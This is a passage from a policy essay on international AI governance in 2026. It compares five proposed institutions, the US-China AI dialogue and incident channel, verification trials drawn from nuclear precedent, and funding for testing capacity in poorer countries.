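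Hatz concludes that the nuclear comparison is useful even where AI differs, because it supplies concepts, helps identify approaches likely to fail and makes ambitious ideas respectable. This is much weaker than claiming that an IAEA for AI would work, and many of the reviewed works advise against copying any single institution. Hatz selected only English-language works written to draw lessons from nuclear history, so scholars who find the comparison pointless are probably underrepresented.

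### Five designs

| Design | Members | Powers | Reason to join | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI agency | States, starting with American allies | Monitor national rules, later audit data centres | Access to advanced chips | Little hold over countries that make their own chips |
| Altman's forum | Governments, experts and companies, led by the United States | Set standards, assess risks | Access to the technology | Dependence on Washington |
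| China's cooperation organisation | 29 signatories, none Western | No clear commitments | Help with building AI at home | Little to say about frontier safety |
| UN route | All 193 member states | Discuss, publish scientific assessments | A voice for every country | No power over developers |
| Network of institutes | National and regional testing bodies | Test models, share methods and findings | Expertise and comparable results | No power to make companies cooperate |

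Belfield's international AI agency would spread the benefits of AI and check that each country's own regulation works. It would grow out of the existing evaluation network. Under a separate chip agreement, only countries that comply with the agency's safeguards could import the most advanced chips. Of the five designs, only this one is built around inspections and has a penalty that inspectors' findings could trigger. However, the prospect of importing chips would influence the United States and China least, though their compliance matters most. American companies design the leading chips, and China is building its own chip industry, so it may see the agreement as a new Baruch Plan. Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to build.

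SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) describes a faster route that Altman proposed in the Financial Times on 1 July 2026. An American-led forum would set standards, provide impartial analysis of AI's abilities and risks, and make the technology available to countries and companies that follow the rules. Altman wrote that it could also "serve as a governance mechanism over the labs". The forum's great advantage is that it would offer technology that most governments want and only a few companies can supply. A country that broke the rules could lose access without a Security Council vote.

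SiliconANGLE identifies enforcement as the open question, because outsiders can see little of what happens inside a data centre. Members would also have to trust Washington to keep its side of the bargain, since a country that followed every rule could still lose its reward because of an unrelated American decision. In June, a US Commerce Department order restricting foreign access briefly forced Anthropic to withdraw two of its models. Tanner and colleagues report that many countries in Pax Silica, an American-led group on the supply of chips and minerals, have since sought reassurance that they will keep access to American models.

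China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it in Shanghai in July 2026. Asia Times (2026) reports partnerships with 28 nations, probably the same group without China. The strongest argument for the organisation is that it offers to help poorer countries build their own AI, which many of them want more than safety rules. But experts at a meeting summarised by Tanner and colleagues noted that it had no Western members and few African ones, and described it as more about appearances than clear commitments. They thought China had so far done more for other countries by releasing open-weight models than through diplomacy.

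The UN has the best claim to speak for the world. All 193 member states could take part in the first Global Dialogue in Geneva, and the UN's scientific panel gives them common evidence. But neither the Dialogue nor the panel can inspect a data centre or delay a model, and the General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session of the Dialogue. One expert at the same meeting thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions, as a conductor does an orchestra.

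*AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026) proposes building up many national and regional institutes and connecting them through common standards. The internet works this way. One organisation develops technical standards, others distribute addresses in each region, and none controls the whole network. If one institute makes a mistake or comes under political pressure, others can challenge its findings. Local institutes can also notice problems that a distant agency would miss, such as failures in a local language.

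The internet comparison is weaker when it comes to restraining developers. Network operators gain from following common standards, but a developer has no such reason to let an institute delay its next model. The network of institutes would therefore have to rely on national laws that give them access. Komaitis acknowledges that AI is far more concentrated than the internet, and sees the institutes as a way for governments to depend less on companies for evidence.

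Governments can use more than one design. Many scholars in Hatz's review expect several overlapping institutions. A network that can already test models would give an international agency trained staff and proven methods. But governments could cite their membership of a lenient body as a reason not to join a demanding one.

### The United States and China by December 2026

The American and Chinese governments moved towards limited cooperation on AI during 2026. After President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May, China's foreign ministry announced that the two leaders had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). American and Chinese teams discussed AI alongside trade shortly before President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September (Xinhua, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*,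 2026).

At the September summit, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue in November and set up a channel for AI incidents. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported no major breakthroughs, although some experts thought the new working groups were important for keeping problems from escalating. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, while China called them the AI Dialogue.

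In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed three subjects for the November talks. First, the two sides should agree on what counts as a major risk. Second, they should decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens if a country fails to report. Third, they should give more countries a voice. The second subject would make reporting an obligation, rather than just providing a telephone line for it. But a week before the end of the summit season's main meeting in Shenzhen, the public still had few answers.

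Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides expected to share good practice on testing models before release and keeping people in command of the technology. The aim was partly to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that public statements did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

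On 19 November, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was almost completely good but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. Reports differ on what he then rejected. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relied on White House pool reports, says he opposed "any form of robust regulation". The Turkish agency Anadolu's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) says he opposed "globalist regulation". A president who opposes only "globalist" rules could still accept strong American ones, but either version of the remark leaves little room for an international agency with power over American developers.

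At the same meeting, Xi called for cooperation on safety and for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). This puts China closer to the language of the Call for Control, but it is not an offer to admit inspectors. The published terms of the September agreement don't mention inspections.

Competition continued alongside the talks. Days before Trump's speech, the United States moved to stop several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced AI chips (Business Standard, *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*, 2026). At home, the American government has relied on companies' promises. In late September, after a meeting at the White House, leading AI firms signed what they called a "morally binding" accord to police themselves (Euronews, *Top AI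 and tech firms sign 'morally binding' accord to 'self-police' development*, 2026).

On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the US-China dialogue on AI as planned for that month. In it, Gilad Abiri argues that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. They would then move from warning each other about accidents to agreeing on how to prevent them, and each would want to know whether the other's developers had complied.

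### What others could do without them

The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, according to the UN panel's figures in Tanner and colleagues. An arrangement that included neither country would cover at most about 10% of that computing power, and it could not slow the race or verify what happens inside the leading companies.

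The group could still set conditions for selling models in its own markets. If the EU, Canada, Japan and others required the same tests, most American developers would probably run them to keep those customers. By October, Komaitis notes, more than 30 countries had signed the Call for Control, so the market could be large. But a rule about sales wouldn't cover models that a company uses only internally, and a developer might delay releasing a model in those countries rather than accept the tests. The group could also share incident reports and warn hospitals, banks and ports about new methods of attack.

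Some members also control parts of the chip supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japanese companies supply essential materials. These countries could in theory demand safety commitments in return, but they are unlikely to use this power against Washington because they rely on the United States for military protection and ASML's machines contain American technology.

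A more realistic contribution would be to test verification methods before the United States and China need them. The United Kingdom and Norway did this for nuclear disarmament. In a 2009 exercise, Norway played a country with nuclear weapons, Britain played one without them, and British inspectors followed the dismantling of a mock warhead. The two countries also developed a device that measured a sealed container and showed only a green or red light, so inspectors could confirm its contents without learning how to build a bomb.

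AI inspectors need a similar way to check a training run without learning a company's methods. France and Canada, for example, could let each other's inspectors count chips and repeat parts of a training run at Mistral AI and Cohere. A trial between friendly countries would not show whether the method could withstand determined cheating by a rival. To make the trial harder, one team could try to hide a forbidden run while the other looks for it. The results would at least give negotiators measured detection rates in place of some of today's guesses.

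### What poorer countries would need

The UN received more than 1,500 written submissions before the Global Dialogue. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank building capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. The two aims overlap for a government that has nobody who can interpret a safety test. Such a government can't judge whether a foreign result applies to its own schools or clinics, or tell a useful warning from a sales pitch.

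Each poorer country needs a few specialists who understand foreign evaluations, can write tests in local languages and know how local institutions use AI, but it doesn't need its own laboratory to examine every frontier model. Komaitis suggests regional as well as national centres. If a post costs $150,000 a year, including computing and training, 30 national institutes with 15 staff each would cost $67.5 million a year. Five regional centres with 40 staff each, plus two specialists in each of the 30 countries, would cost $39 million. The regional plan is cheaper and gives each centre enough people to run difficult tests, but the countries in a region would have to agree on priorities and trust a centre that may be in a neighbouring country.

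Access to models may be harder to obtain than money. For closed models, institutes need secure access to the same version that richer countries test, with enough free use to repeat the important results. Developers will worry about theft, especially if institutes ask for versions without safeguards. Komaitis proposes accreditation, so that institutes can prove they have the technical skills and security to handle frontier systems. Companies or richer governments could first let staff from poorer countries work in an established laboratory, then give them remote access once their own centre qualifies.

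Current offers of money are small or serve other purposes. According to IANS, the $20 million Xi promised at the Shenzhen summit is for cooperation among Asia-Pacific economies and covers clean energy and small businesses as well as digital technology. The first grants planned under Pax Silica, of $1 million to $50 million each, are for tracking shipments of chips and minerals. Neither Xi's pledge nor these grants would pay for a testing centre in East Africa.

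Besides carrying out inspections, the IAEA helps poorer members use nuclear technology for purposes such as cancer treatment and crop improvement, so they benefit from the agency even if they never wanted nuclear weapons. An AI arrangement could offer a similar bargain, combining testing duties with training, computing time and model access. The funding should last for several years and not depend on a single donor. Otherwise a change of government in Washington or Beijing could end it, and the specialists a country had trained could leave for an AI company.
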